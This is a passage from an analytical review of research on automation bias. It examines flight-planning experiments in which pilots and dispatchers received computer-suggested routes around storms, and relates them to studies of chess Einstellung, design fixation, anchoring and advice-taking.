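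This small change matters because a count of none against four would have been the experiment's best evidence, though not conclusive ($p \approx 0.09$), that a plan does more harm when it arrives unasked, but three against four is no evidence of that. The published counts are more trustworthy because the researchers had finished collecting and checking their data by then. Still, a result that depends on how someone classified two or three routes doesn't firmly support either view.

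### One bad route, always in third place

Only one of the four cases had a poor suggestion, so the claim that the computer's plan can lead pilots into a bad decision depends on a single weather map. The general effect of a poor suggestion can't be separated from the peculiarities of that map. For example, the better, western route had moderate turbulence near the end, which gave pilots a reason to reject it. Fewer pilots might have settled for the eastern route if the western one had been smooth all the way, and more might have if the two severe storms had been a little farther apart. Two more cases with poor suggestions would have shown how much the result varies.

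The fixed order of the cases adds to the difficulty. By the time pilots in the automatic group reached the San Antonio case, they had received two good proposals from the computer and may have learned to trust it. The sketchers had practised finding their own routes twice. If the researchers had varied the order, they could have compared pilots who saw the poor suggestion first with pilots who saw it last.

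However, a run of good proposals before a bad one is realistic. An airline pilot who used such a tool every day would have seen hundreds of sound routes before the first dangerous one, so if trust builds up in this way, the experiment understates the problem. With daily use, pilots could also learn that the program ignores forecast uncertainty, which would help them. Three hours is too short to observe either effect.

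The setting left out much of a pilot's work. Pilots had no second crew member to disagree with them, no air traffic controller to refuse a request and no view through a window. Their decisions were also less final than the data suggest. In the Oakland case, one on-request pilot took the computer's northern route but said he would keep watching the storms. The pilot who revised his western route to San Antonio meant to change it again if the weather developed differently. The researchers recorded each pilot's choice a few minutes into the flight and could not find out who would later have turned around.

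### The dispatchers

Airline dispatchers draw up the initial flight plan on the ground and help flight crews revise it after takeoff. Smith and McCoy planned to test 30 dispatchers alongside the 30 pilots and were particularly interested in how the two professions would differ. Twenty-seven dispatchers took part. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, published by NASA in January 1993, reports the dispatcher study and describes it as identical to the experiment with pilots.

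Repeating the experiment with dispatchers was a good way to find out whether the result depends on who took part, but it couldn't fix weaknesses in the materials. Because the experiment was identical, the dispatchers saw the same situations as the pilots, with the single brittle case in the same position, and the automatic group heard the same sentences read aloud.

Smith's 1997 paper on brittleness covers both pilots and dispatchers, 57 people in all. Smith concludes that a computer's suggestion early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can significantly affect how they assess the situation and weigh the alternatives, and that a poor suggestion can strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

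The abstract gives no counts, but Smith and colleagues later reported in a handbook chapter that people were 31% more likely to choose the very poor plan when the computer suggested it. This could be a relative increase, meaning 31 more people choose the plan for every 100 who would have chosen it anyway. It could also be an increase of 31 percentage points, meaning 31 more people choose it out of every 100 who receive the suggestion.

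The pilots' results help to decide between them. Among the pilots, four against one is a relative increase of 300%, or 30 percentage points. Now suppose that the 27 dispatchers formed three equal groups of nine, and call the number who chose the eastern route $a$ in the automatic group and $s$ in the sketching group. With pilots and dispatchers together, each group has 19 people. A relative increase of 31% would require

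$$\frac{4+a}{1+s} \approx 1.31$$

With no more than nine dispatchers in a group, this works only if $a$ is no larger than $s$. In other words, the suggestion would have had no harmful effect on the dispatchers at all, or even a helpful one. That is hard to reconcile with a paper that used both professions to argue that early suggestions can do harm. If the figure means percentage points, the sum is

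$$\frac{4+a}{19} - \frac{1+s}{19} \approx 0.31$$

which makes $a - s$ about 3. The dispatchers would then have shown a difference of roughly three in nine, almost the same as the pilots' three in ten. The exact value would be 31.6 points, close enough for rounding to explain the rest. So the 31% almost certainly means percentage points, and a reader who takes it for a relative increase will badly underestimate the effect that Smith and colleagues had in mind.

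In this reconstruction, the combined results differ by six people between two groups of 19. That gives a two-sided exact $p$ somewhere between 0.04 and 0.10, depending on how many sketchers chose the eastern route. This is stronger evidence than the pilots' result alone and suggests that a real effect is more likely than not, but it is still borderline. It also doesn't show whether timing mattered, because "early" in the 1997 conclusion only describes when the suggestion appeared, and there was no comparison with a later one.

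These publications report only two experiments, both by one team, with one piece of software and one poor route, so counting publications could overstate how often researchers have observed this effect. *An empirical evaluation of computer-based tools to aid in enroute flight planning* (Layton, Smith and colleagues, 1992) had already compared the pilots' behaviour on two of the four cases. The NASA account, the 1994 article and most of the 1997 paper draw on the same 30 pilots.

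### Keeping people involved

In the San Antonio case, Layton and colleagues wrote, fewer pilots selected poor plans when they had to sketch their own routes. But S6 did all the work himself and still ended up between the two storms. The researchers therefore rejected as "too simplistic" the principle that designers should keep people involved by avoiding excessive automation. Designers, they concluded, have to work out how a particular tool will affect people's thinking in a given kind of situation.

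The best supported of the paper's conclusions from this case is that involvement does not guarantee a sound plan, since a single counterexample is enough to show this and S6 provides one. Showing that involvement makes poor plans less common would take a reliable comparison of rates, which ten pilots per group cannot supply. The Oakland flight also gives a reason to doubt that claim, because the pilots who did most of the work themselves were the most likely to choose the slower side of the storm.

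Layton and colleagues found clear evidence that the four pilots in the automatic group who chose the eastern route had generated and evaluated alternatives rather than simply accepting the computer's proposal. These pilots had the same maps as everyone else, so the reason they returned to the computer's route must lie in what they examined and how they compared it.

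## How does seeing a plan first change what the planner looks at?

A pilot who builds his own route has to consult the map at each turn to decide where to go next. When he is given a finished route, he can check its total time and fuel and glance at its shape without looking closely at the places where the choice was hard. Layton and colleagues found the clearest example in the flight from Portland, where most of the pilots who sketched their own routes kept farther from the storm than the other pilots did.

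### One turn north of the storm

A route around the north of that storm passes a navigational fix labelled DPR. From there a pilot can continue to the fix RWF, staying north of the storm, or start turning south towards the destination by way of FSD. The computer's route includes the early turn, which saves fuel but passes close to the forecast storm.

Sketchers had to face this choice because their tool had them build a route by clicking on one fix after another, so at DPR they had to pick the next leg. To do that they zoomed in, and the enlarged map showed how close the leg to FSD came to the storm. Layton and colleagues argue that seeing this while deciding where to go led the sketchers to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong, and so to choose RWF. The sketchers' remarks as they worked support this account. One said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go."

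The pilot identified as S1 had a similar thought about the south side of the storm. He had already drawn a northern route and was drawing a southern one for comparison when he remarked that the storm could move farther south than forecast. He shifted the southern route to allow for it.

Eighteen of the 20 pilots who had a route finder looked at the computer's route on the map of the whole country, often without displaying the airways, and decided that it looked fine. One of them, C4, asked for a route without turbulence or precipitation and then said he wanted to "check and make sure". He looked at the arrival time and the fuel, saw that the route was shorter and left plenty of fuel, and selected it. Those figures could not show him that a storm might move. Another pilot, A9, received the route automatically and compared time, fuel, radar and winds. Smith and colleagues quote him as saying,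 "I really can't see any better way I could plan it right now," though he had not drawn any other route.

Smith and colleagues conclude that an automatic suggestion affects both how planners generate options and how they evaluate them. A sketcher at DPR did both together, because he couldn't add a leg without judging it against the other possible legs. A pilot given a finished route only had to evaluate the whole route at once.

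Layton and colleagues developed this explanation after seeing the results, and it is partly inferred. They concluded that the sketchers had seen the enlarged map because drawing a reasonable northern route more or less required it. Two of the ten sketchers still chose the computer's route, so a close view of the storm did not always make pilots keep their distance. Think-aloud recordings also miss unspoken thoughts, so a pilot who silently judged the margin to be wide enough would look the same as one who never thought about it.

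Working leg by leg can also make a planner miss a better route, as S6 did on the way to San Antonio. He zoomed in on the area around Denver, where the forecast map showed storms just south of Pueblo. The current map, which was the right one for so early in the flight, showed none there. He picked whichever next fix was farther from a storm, made another local choice at the fix after that, and so ended up on the eastern route. He never compared the eastern and western routes as wholes, and the close view that made pilots cautious at DPR contributed to his missing the better one.

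### How many routes and maps the pilots examined

Pilots who receive a finished plan should explore fewer alternatives if the plan simply reduces the work they do. In Layton and colleagues' Portland case, six of the ten pilots who sketched routes explored more than one in detail, compared with one of the ten in each of the other groups. Layton and colleagues counted a route as explored in detail when the pilot produced a flight plan for it on the screen.

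They also counted how many pilots explored more than one class of route, such as routes north and south of a storm. The table gives the number in each group of ten.

| Flight | Sketching only | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Oakland to Joliet | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 | 5 | 9 |

The sketchers explored most on the first two flights, and the automatic group explored most on the last two. The difference over Oakland was not statistically significant. The reversal over Texas is significant across the three groups (p = 0.022), but mainly because of the gap between the automatic and on-request groups. An exact test comparing the automatic group's nine with the on-request group's three gives a p-value of about 0.02, while comparing it with the sketchers' five gives about 0.14.

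Part of the reversal may come from the scoring. A pilot in the automatic group began with one route on the screen, so he may have needed to add only one of another class, while a sketcher had to draw two. Sketching was also slow: two sketchers each made six attempts in the San Antonio case before settling on a route, and a count of classes doesn't reflect most of that effort. But the automatic group had the same advantage in the Portland case, and none of them drew a southern route there.

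A better explanation is that pilots looked for alternatives when something about the proposal bothered them. The route from Portland looked fine on the map, but the route to San Antonio ran between two severe storms, and the one to New Orleans broke the rule about passing upwind of a thunderstorm. Practice could also have contributed, since these two flights always came last.

The researchers also recorded which kinds of information each pilot opened. Across the four flights, each group had 40 opportunities to open each kind. Sketchers opened the radar maps 39 times, on-request pilots 40 times and automatic pilots 38 times. In the same order, the groups opened weather fronts 34, 28 and 31 times, and winds 25, 13 and 22 times. The on-request group therefore opened the least information overall, although its members saw a computer route only after asking for one. If an early plan affected judgment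 mainly by discouraging people from opening data, the automatic group should have opened the least.

Only one difference in the information planners opened was statistically significant. In the Portland case, all ten sketchers and nine on-request pilots displayed the airways, but only five pilots in the automatic group did. The sketchers needed the airways on the screen to draw anything, so their result means little. The five pilots in the automatic group who never displayed the airways are more informative, because they could hardly have compared the two legs out of DPR.

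These counts do not measure how long pilots studied the radar or distinguish the national map from an enlarged view of one storm. The groups opened much the same displays, but pilots with a finished route could still have spent less time on the part that mattered.

### Where chess players look

Researchers can measure this more precisely in chess, by recording which squares a player looks at. The chess experiments build on a finding by the psychologist Abraham Luchins, who in 1942 gave people puzzles about measuring water with three jars. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) describes one in which the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. After a run of puzzles with this solution, most people kept using it on a puzzle that also had a quicker one. When only the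 quicker method worked, many said the puzzle had no solution, though people who had not done the earlier puzzles solved it quickly. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, asked expert chess players to find the shortest forced win in a position that contained two. One was a well-known five-move pattern called smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces. The other took three moves but was less familiar. All the players quickly spotted the smothered mate and said they were looking for something shorter. Half of the International Masters found the three-move win, as did 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, the lowest of the three ranks.

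The researchers then moved one black bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and all of these players found the three-move win. To measure how much the familiar idea had hurt their performance, Bilalić and colleagues gave the changed position to weaker players. Of those rated about 600 points below the International Masters, 63% solved it. Already having a good idea in mind had lowered the experts' performance to roughly that of players three standard deviations weaker.

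The idea also persisted after the position changed. Experts who had seen the original position took 78 seconds to solve the changed one, while similar experts who had not seen the original took 37 seconds.

The researchers recruited new groups of Candidate Masters for the eye-tracking experiment. Players whose position allowed both wins kept looking at the squares involved in the smothered mate while they believed they were searching for alternatives. They spent little time on the squares needed for the shorter win, and none of them found it, whereas every player whose position lacked the smothered mate did.

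Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 novices and found that a familiar-looking move was less likely to hold players' attention if it was a blunder. In one problem the familiar-looking move was good but not the best. Eight players in each group chose it, and they kept looking at the part of the board involved in that move throughout. The nine experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere. In three other problems the familiar-looking move was a blunder. None of the experts chose it, most novices also avoided it, and both groups shifted their attention away from it.

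Both the chess players and the pilots searched more widely when the first option had a visible flaw. A proposal that passes a quick check may therefore narrow people's search more than one with an obvious flaw. Where the planning system is brittle, this narrowing would be most dangerous when the flaw in its plan is hard to see.

Gaze is ambiguous evidence, however, because a player may keep looking at one corner after he has already decided to move there. Bilalić and colleagues have stronger evidence that the familiar idea does harm, since removing it changed who solved the problem. But that idea came from the player's own memory, so their result applies at least as directly to a planner's own first sketch as to a computer's route.

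### Ideas that someone else supplies

Research on design is closer to the pilots' situation, because participants are given the first idea. In 1991 Jansson and Smith (the psychologist Steven Smith, not Philip Smith of the flight-planning team) introduced the term design fixation for "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what designers produce. *Where next for fixation* (2017) says their tasks included designing a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof coffee cup. Some participants received only the brief, while others also saw a picture of an existing solution.

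People who had seen the picture produced about as many designs as those who had not, but copied more of its features. According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, this held for four problems and for experienced designers. Some pictures contained deliberate flaws that contradicted the brief, and *Studying design fixation with a computer based task* notes that people repeated such features even after being told to avoid them.

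Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993), in *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, measured the effect of seeing examples in a study of 94 students. The students had 20 minutes to invent toys and another 20 to invent creatures for an imaginary planet. Before each task, 50 of them saw three examples for 90 seconds. The example toys all used a ball and electronics and involved a lot of physical activity, and the example creatures all had four legs, two antennae and a tail.

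Students who saw the examples produced as many ideas as those who did not, about three per task. But 31% of their toys used a ball, compared with 11% in the other group, and 37% of their creatures had a tail, compared with 15%. Averaged over the three shared features, the rate was 35% for toys, compared with 22% in the other group, and 24% for creatures, compared with 11%. Counting ideas would not have revealed this effect. Similarly, counting the routes a pilot explores can fail to reveal that he is considering fewer aspects of them.

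In further experiments, Steven Smith and colleagues found that a 23-minute task between the examples and the drawing did not significantly weaken the effect. Telling students to make their ideas very different from the examples did not significantly weaken it either, so the students were probably not just trying to please the experimenter. The pilots who heard a researcher announce the computer's route may have been.

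Only some examples cause design fixation, though. In *Fixation Effects*, Purcell, Williams and Gero found it when they showed the original picture to designers from the original discipline. They did not find it with a second picture or with designers from other disciplines. How strongly an example constrains people seems to depend on how it relates to what they already know, so results from students drawing aliens cannot show how large the effect is for pilots.

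Generative AI can supply new examples on demand, which might free designers from an early idea or tie them more closely to it. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people to sketch as many ideas as they could for a chatbot's avatar in 20 minutes. Everyone saw the same example, a character with 14 distinctive features. Some worked without further help, some could search Google Images, and some could use the image generator Midjourney. Two raters who did not know the study's purpose counted how many of the 14 features reappeared in each sketch.

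The participants with Midjourney copied the example more than either of the other groups. They also produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas than those who worked without help. The researchers had supplied the example, but using Midjourney seems to have made participants fixate on it more. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues attribute this partly to the prompts people wrote, since someone who describes the example in a prompt will get polished variations of it back. In other cases people became attached to the AI's images instead, which the researchers call fixation displacement.

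That experiment took place in May 2023 with a version of Midjourney that is long since outdated. *Inkspire* (2025), which presents an AI sketching tool meant to reduce fixation, describes the experimental results as contradictory, since many studies suggest that generative AI helps people produce more ideas. *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025) applies the concept of fixation to the models themselves and examines how fixation in their output affects people who develop ideas with them. If a model keeps producing one kind of solution, asking it for more suggestions may not widen the search much.

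### Ideas that fail to come to mind

Memory research suggests why seeing one idea might make it harder to think of others. People who try to name the American states after seeing some of the names recall fewer than people who start without any. This effect, called part-set cuing, is surprising because the names look like helpful hints. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that it may be related to the chess effect.

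Steven Smith, in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*, explains it as competition. Recalling something is like drawing from a bag in which some items are easier to draw than others. Each item that a person sees or recalls becomes easier to draw again, which lowers the chance of drawing the rest. If $s_i$ is the strength of item $i$, a simple version of the model gives

$$P(i) = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

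Suppose four kinds of route are equally likely to occur to a pilot. The western route then has a 25% chance of occurring to him on each attempt, and a 24% chance of not occurring to him in five attempts. If seeing the eastern route makes it five times as likely to come to mind as each of the others, the western route's chance on each attempt falls to 12.5%, and its chance of not occurring to him in five attempts rises to 51%. The true figure would be higher than 51%, because each time he returned to the eastern route, it would become more likely to come to mind again.

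Warning people to ignore what they saw first may not help much. In one experiment that Smith describes, people who had seen the word ANALOGY had great difficulty completing A_L_ _GY as ALLERGY, even when the researchers told them not to think of the misleading words.

Blocked recall could explain why pilots who saw a northern route from Portland drew no southern one. But a failure to think of going west cannot explain why four pilots accepted the eastern route to San Antonio, because Layton and colleagues report that several pilots in the automatic group produced the western route and then rejected it. The screen showed turbulence, fuel and arrival time, but the pilots had to remember for themselves that the forecast could be wrong, and they might have failed to do so. The experiments on word lists do not test this kind of forgetting, so applying them to a pilot's reasons is speculative.

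### Looking less or asking a different question

Pilots who received a finished route may have looked at less of the relevant information, or looked for less time. Alternatively, they may have looked at much the same information but asked only whether the route was acceptable, not what would happen if the storm moved.

If seeing a plan first led planners to look at less information, they should have opened fewer displays and explored fewer alternatives, and automatically showing them an enlarged map of the storm should remove most of the effect. If it instead kept them from asking "What if this storm moves north?", they could open every display and still overlook the danger. An enlarged map would then help only if it happened to raise that question, while asking it should help even without new data.

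The San Antonio case suggests that pilots who saw a plan first failed to question the weather, rather than that they looked at less information. All ten pilots in the automatic group opened the radar, and nine explored more than one class of route. Those who returned to the eastern route after rejecting the western one for its turbulence had the two severe storms on their maps. Yet Layton and colleagues found no evidence that these pilots had considered how uncertain the weather around the eastern route was. We can't separate the two explanations in the Portland case, because the sketchers got a close view of the storm and a reason to think about it at the same time. Looking less probably played some part there, because half of the automatic group never displayed the airways.

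The chess players, by contrast, knew they should look for a shorter win and said they were doing so, but their eyes stayed on the squares of the longer one. People evidently can't work out where to look from a general instruction to find something better. A specific question such as "What if this storm moves north?" directs a pilot to the gap between the storm and his route. This may be why choosing a leg at DPR worked so well for the sketchers, though Layton and colleagues never varied the view and the question separately.

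## How does the machine's plan change the way alternatives are weighed?

A planner can find a better plan than the computer's and still reject it. On the flight to San Antonio, pilot A9 compared the computer's eastern route with the original one on time, fuel and turbulence before opening any weather map. He then studied the weather and sketched his own western route. The forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet on the last third of that route, so he rejected it and took the computer's. In an interview afterwards, he said he would prefer the western route.

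Layton and colleagues describe two other pilots who had similar trouble. C8 asked the computer for a route and got the eastern one. He then sketched a western alternative, saw moderate turbulence late in the flight, and raised the altitude of that leg to avoid it. He tried to find out what was causing the turbulence, checked the eastern route again, and eventually chose the western one. S1, who could only sketch routes, tried changing the altitude on a route much farther west but kept the route as it was because of the fuel.

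C8 repaired the fault and S1 put up with it, but A9 dropped the route because of it. A9 could have tried C8's repair, since his aircraft could fly as high as 33,000 feet. The pilots' other options may explain part of the difference. S1's other routes at that point also had serious drawbacks. The original route ran into a storm too tall to fly over, and an earlier western sketch left little fuel. A9 could go back to the computer's route, which had no turbulence in the forecast. C8 could have done the same, but he kept working on his alternative.

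According to Layton and colleagues, several pilots in the automatic group, like A9, sketched the western route or got it by relaxing the limits, then went back to the computer's route because they saw no other plausible one.

### Rejecting a plan on one criterion

Amos Tversky described this kind of shortcut in 1972 and called it elimination by aspects. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks, such as smooth air along the whole route. The chooser picks an aspect, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this with other aspects until one option remains. Important aspects are more likely to come up early, but the order is partly random, so the same person may choose differently on another day. A pilot who weighed trade-offs could accept some turbulence on a route that stayed farther from the storms. A pilot who used elimination by aspects and checked for smooth air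 first would discard that route without considering its distance from the storms.

With only two options, the aspects they share make no difference. If $u_E$ is the total weight of the aspects that only the eastern route has, and $u_W$ is the total for the western route, the theory gives

$$P(\text{east}) = \frac{u_E}{u_E + u_W}$$

Suppose the eastern route's only advantage is smooth air and the western route's only advantage is its distance from severe storms. A pilot who gives distance three times the weight of smoothness will choose the eastern route 25% of the time. If nothing reminds him how fast the storms can grow, and he weights the two equally, he will choose it 50% of the time. These weights are invented, but the software did favour smoothness over distance. It listed the turbulence on each leg of a route by default, and no display showed how far the forecast might be wrong.

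The computer's route also had an advantage in the check that A9 used. The route finder had searched for a path with no forecast turbulence, so its route was bound to pass a turbulence check based on the same forecast, while a pilot's own sketch might not. When people compare any planning aid's plan with their own on a criterion that the program optimised, the program's plan will usually look better. That plan's weaknesses are more likely to lie in whatever the program left out.

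This makes it hard to say whether A9 judged the two routes unevenly. He may have applied one strict standard to both, which only the computer's route could meet. Or he may already have favoured the computer's route and judged the other more harshly. To find out, a researcher could have the computer propose a route with some turbulence and see whether pilots accepted it. The experiment couldn't test this because the automatic search always excluded turbulence.

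Pilots took the shortcut of rejecting routes on a single criterion even when the software hadn't suggested a route. S6, the sketcher who reached the eastern route unaided, eliminated western routes at each fix because the next leg would take him closer to a storm. Layton and colleagues saw pilots take this shortcut with all three versions of the software.

A suggestion may matter more after planners have rejected an alternative. Once the pilots in the automatic group had rejected the western route, they accepted the computer's eastern route because it was left over, not because they had found it good. This saves effort, and it is reasonable if the remaining plan has passed every check that matters. But these pilots showed no sign of considering what would happen if the forecast around the eastern route was wrong.

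A9 received no new weather data before the interview, so his change of mind suggests that he already knew enough to ask. Even if the researchers' questions hinted at a mistake, he needed his own knowledge of storms to see what it was.

### Three explanations of anchoring

If A9 did lean towards the computer's route, calling him anchored would not explain why. Layton and colleagues complained that "overreliance" describes the direction of an influence but not its cause, and Mussweiler, Englich and Strack make the same complaint about "anchoring" in *Anchoring effect*. They review several explanations, three of which could apply to plans.

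Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. A person starts from the anchor, moves in the direction that seems right, and stops at the first plausible answer. Someone who doesn't know the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, the freezing point of water, and go down until the number sounds plausible. Since plausible answers cover a range, the person stops at the edge nearest the anchor. Insufficient adjustment can't easily explain why people stay close to an anchor that seemed plausible from the start, because they had no reason to move at all.

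In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, Strack and Mussweiler proposed selective accessibility, the idea that an anchor changes which facts come to mind. To compare a quantity with an anchor, people test whether the two could be equal and search their memory for facts that fit. Those facts are then the easiest to recall when people make their own estimate. In a later experiment by Mussweiler and Strack, people judged whether the average German car cost more or less than either 40,000 or 20,000 marks. Those who saw the higher price then recognised words such as "Mercedes" and "BMW" faster, while those who saw the lower price recognised words such as "VW" faster.

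The third explanation is that people reasonably infer that the anchor is informative. In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins gives the example of someone who bids for a four-bedroom house by starting from the price of the three-bedroom house next door. Starting there is sensible, and the only mistake would be to adjust too little for the extra bedroom. On this view, a pilot who gives weight to a computer's route is using evidence, and he goes wrong only if he overestimates how good it is.

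The explanations make different predictions about experts and about anchors that people know to be worthless.

| Explanation | Experts compared with novices | An anchor known to be worthless |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | Weaker pull, because fewer answers seem acceptable to them | Still pulls anyone who starts from it |
| Selective accessibility | Equal or stronger pull, because they have more facts to retrieve | Still pulls, because making the comparison is enough |
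| Reasonable inference | Weaker pull, because they need the information less | No pull |

Uninformative anchors can affect judgments, at least numerical ones. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune is the classic case, and Mussweiler and colleagues report that people gave higher estimates of Gandhi's age after considering whether he had lived to 140. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* reports a survey in which scientists rated papers they had cited. Their ratings shifted with the papers' citation counts, which are somewhat informative, and also with meaningless access codes. Reasonable inference therefore can't fully explain the effect, though it may explain much of it when the anchor is real advice.

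The best-known evidence on experts comes from trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience. They sentenced a defendant in a case where a computer science student, playing the prosecutor, demanded either 34 months or 12. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer. The demand influenced inexperienced law students to a similar degree. Expertise did not visibly reduce the effect, and of the three explanations, only selective accessibility predicts this.

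Selective accessibility has done badly in later tests, however. Harris et al. (2019) looked for evidence of it in five experiments and found none, although they consider anchoring itself remarkably robust. *Anchoring Revisited* reports a test that asked people either whether the river Elbe was longer than 543 km or whether it was shorter. People who search mainly for supporting facts should tend to answer yes to either question, but yes and no were equally common. In support of selective accessibility, Bahník and Strack report in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* a pattern in temperature estimates that they think the rival explanations can hardly account for.

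Recent evidence also casts doubt on insufficient adjustment. If people move step by step away from an anchor, those with less time should end up closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and found no effect of time. In the first study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a number about half or twice the true length. Estimates were about 1,570 km longer after high anchors than after low ones, but hurrying people did not significantly increase this difference.

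That study is a weak test because the people with a time limit did not report feeling more time pressure than the others, even though they finished in about half the time. Two of the four studies used unusual ways of answering and found no anchoring, so they provide little evidence about what causes it. Röseler and colleagues want to discard the current version of the model but still think some form of adjustment is the most promising explanation.

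No explanation of number anchoring is settled, so none can simply be applied to routes. Adjustment fits the pilots worst. It predicts that they would change the computer's route a little and stop too soon, but most pilots who had a route finder on the flight from Portland took its route unchanged. Selective accessibility and reasonable inference both fit. A9 may have found it easier to think of points in the eastern route's favour, or he may have trusted a program that had already given him two good routes. Telling some pilots that the route on the screen had been picked at random from a list could separate these explanations. If they still favoured it, inference could not be the reason.

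In a study by Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, experts who listed arguments against an anchor were less affected by it. The researchers took this as support for selective accessibility. But a person who relies on inference would also trust a number less after thinking of reasons to doubt it, so the result is consistent with both explanations.

### Measuring the pull

For numbers such as a fuel estimate, researchers can use the weight of advice. Suppose a pilot expects to land with 11,000 pounds of fuel, the computer says 14,000, and he settles on 12,000:

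$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{12{,}000 - 11{,}000}{14{,}000 - 11{,}000} \approx 0.33$$

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the computer's figure, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it. The measure is undefined if the computer's figure equals the person's initial figure, because the denominator is then zero. If the person moves away from the advice, the weight is negative, and researchers typically record it as zero. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) point out in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* that this biases the averages towards advice-taking.

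An average weight can also fail to match what any individual did. If two pilots ignore the computer and a third adopts its figure, the mean is 0.33, the same as if all three had moved a third of the way. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) therefore model advice-taking in two stages, in which people decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise have a weight between 0 and 1. Advice can also make people surer of an estimate without changing it. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022) argue in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* that research on single best guesses has missed this effect.

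In machine-first planning, a more basic problem is that a pilot who sees the computer's figure before forming a view has no first estimate to put into the formula. Asking him for one beforehand would make the session human-first. A researcher could use the average guess of pilots who never saw the figure, but that average is a poor substitute for what a particular pilot would have thought.

The anchoring index avoids the problem by comparing two groups, one that sees a high anchor and one that sees a low anchor:

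$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{typical estimate after high anchor} - \text{typical estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

The trial judges' sentences differed by almost 8 months when the demands differed by 22 months, so the index is about 0.36. It is nearly the same for the wheel of fortune. People don't have to make an estimate before seeing the advice, so the index works for machine-first advice, provided that the researcher is willing to show some people a misleading number. It doesn't show whether people were wrong to move toward the number they saw, because people who get figures from an excellent adviser should have an index close to 1.

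Neither formula works for routes, because routes can't be subtracted from each other. Counting the legs that two routes share would often misstate how similar they are. The cautious and the riskier route out of Portland could share most of their legs and differ mainly in the choice that mattered, where to turn after DPR.

The logic of the anchoring index does carry over, however. A researcher could have the computer propose the eastern route to half the pilots and the western route to the other half, then compare how many in each half fly east:

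$$P(\text{east} \mid \text{east proposed}) - P(\text{east} \mid \text{west proposed})$$

A difference of 0 would mean that the proposal had no effect on the choice between the two, and a difference of 1 would mean that it completely determined the choice. Layton and colleagues proposed the eastern route to every pilot in the automatic group, so their data lack the second term needed to calculate the difference.

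### When people give advice too little weight

Much of the research on advice reports that people rely on it too little. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people give advice less weight than their own opinion, and that an adviser can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events. The students then saw each question again with their own answer and another student's, drawn at random from a pool of 50, and could revise their answer. They earned a bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average. On average, students gave the advice a weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 had an average weight below one half. Students who knew more gave the advice less weight, and everyone tended to discount advice that was far from their own answer.

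Yaniv's sample question shows how this can leave people with a less accurate answer. A student guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, and the adviser says 1830. Moving 27% of the way toward the adviser's date gives 1885. Moving halfway gives 1867 or 1868, very close to the true date of 1869. Averaging won't always work so well, but two independent guesses often err in opposite directions, so averaging them cancels some of the error. People who stick to their own guess lose that benefit.

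Bailey and colleagues combined 129 datasets from more than 17,000 people and found that people moved, on average, 39% of the way from their own answer to the adviser's. That figure may be too high because studies that found smaller shifts seem less likely to have been published. People moved 48% of the way when the adviser seemed good and 32% when the adviser seemed poor. When they knew little about the adviser's quality, they moved 35% of the way on questions with a definite answer and 55% on matters of opinion or uncertain forecasts. Choosing a route around a storm is more like an uncertain forecast, so the usual finding that people underweight advice may not apply to it, even when the pilot has a view of his own.

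These results don't contradict the flight-planning experiments, because the weight of advice can only be calculated for people who have already given an answer. Yaniv argues that people underweight advice because they know the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the adviser's. A pilot who sees the computer's route first has few reasons of his own to weigh against it. A9 produced an alternative only after studying the computer's route, and he gave it up at the first fault he found.

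A recent experiment on timing adds little here. In *Bias by Necessity*, a paper mostly about language models, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) asked 289 people trivia questions, such as the length of the Mississippi. Some saw a number that was clearly too high or too low before they read background information, and others saw it afterwards. Estimates were closer to the number when it came first. This resembles the case of A9, who compared routes before he looked at the weather. But everyone in the experiment saw the number before estimating, so it did not compare people who had formed a view with people who had not, and the numbers were not advice from a machine.

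The figures in the paper are also inconsistent. Wu and colleagues report an effect of 0.52 standard deviations, within the range of 0.35 to 0.55 that their theory predicted. But the averages and spreads they give imply an effect of about 0.79, and their test statistic implies about 0.76. Either effect would be in the same direction as the reported one but larger than the theory predicted.

Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015), in *Pushing away from representative advice*, made the comparison that Wu and colleagues did not. In five studies, some people saw advice before forming an opinion, while others made their own estimate first and revised it after seeing the advice. Those who saw the advice first made fewer estimates close to it because they adjusted away from it, so early advice did not simply attract them.

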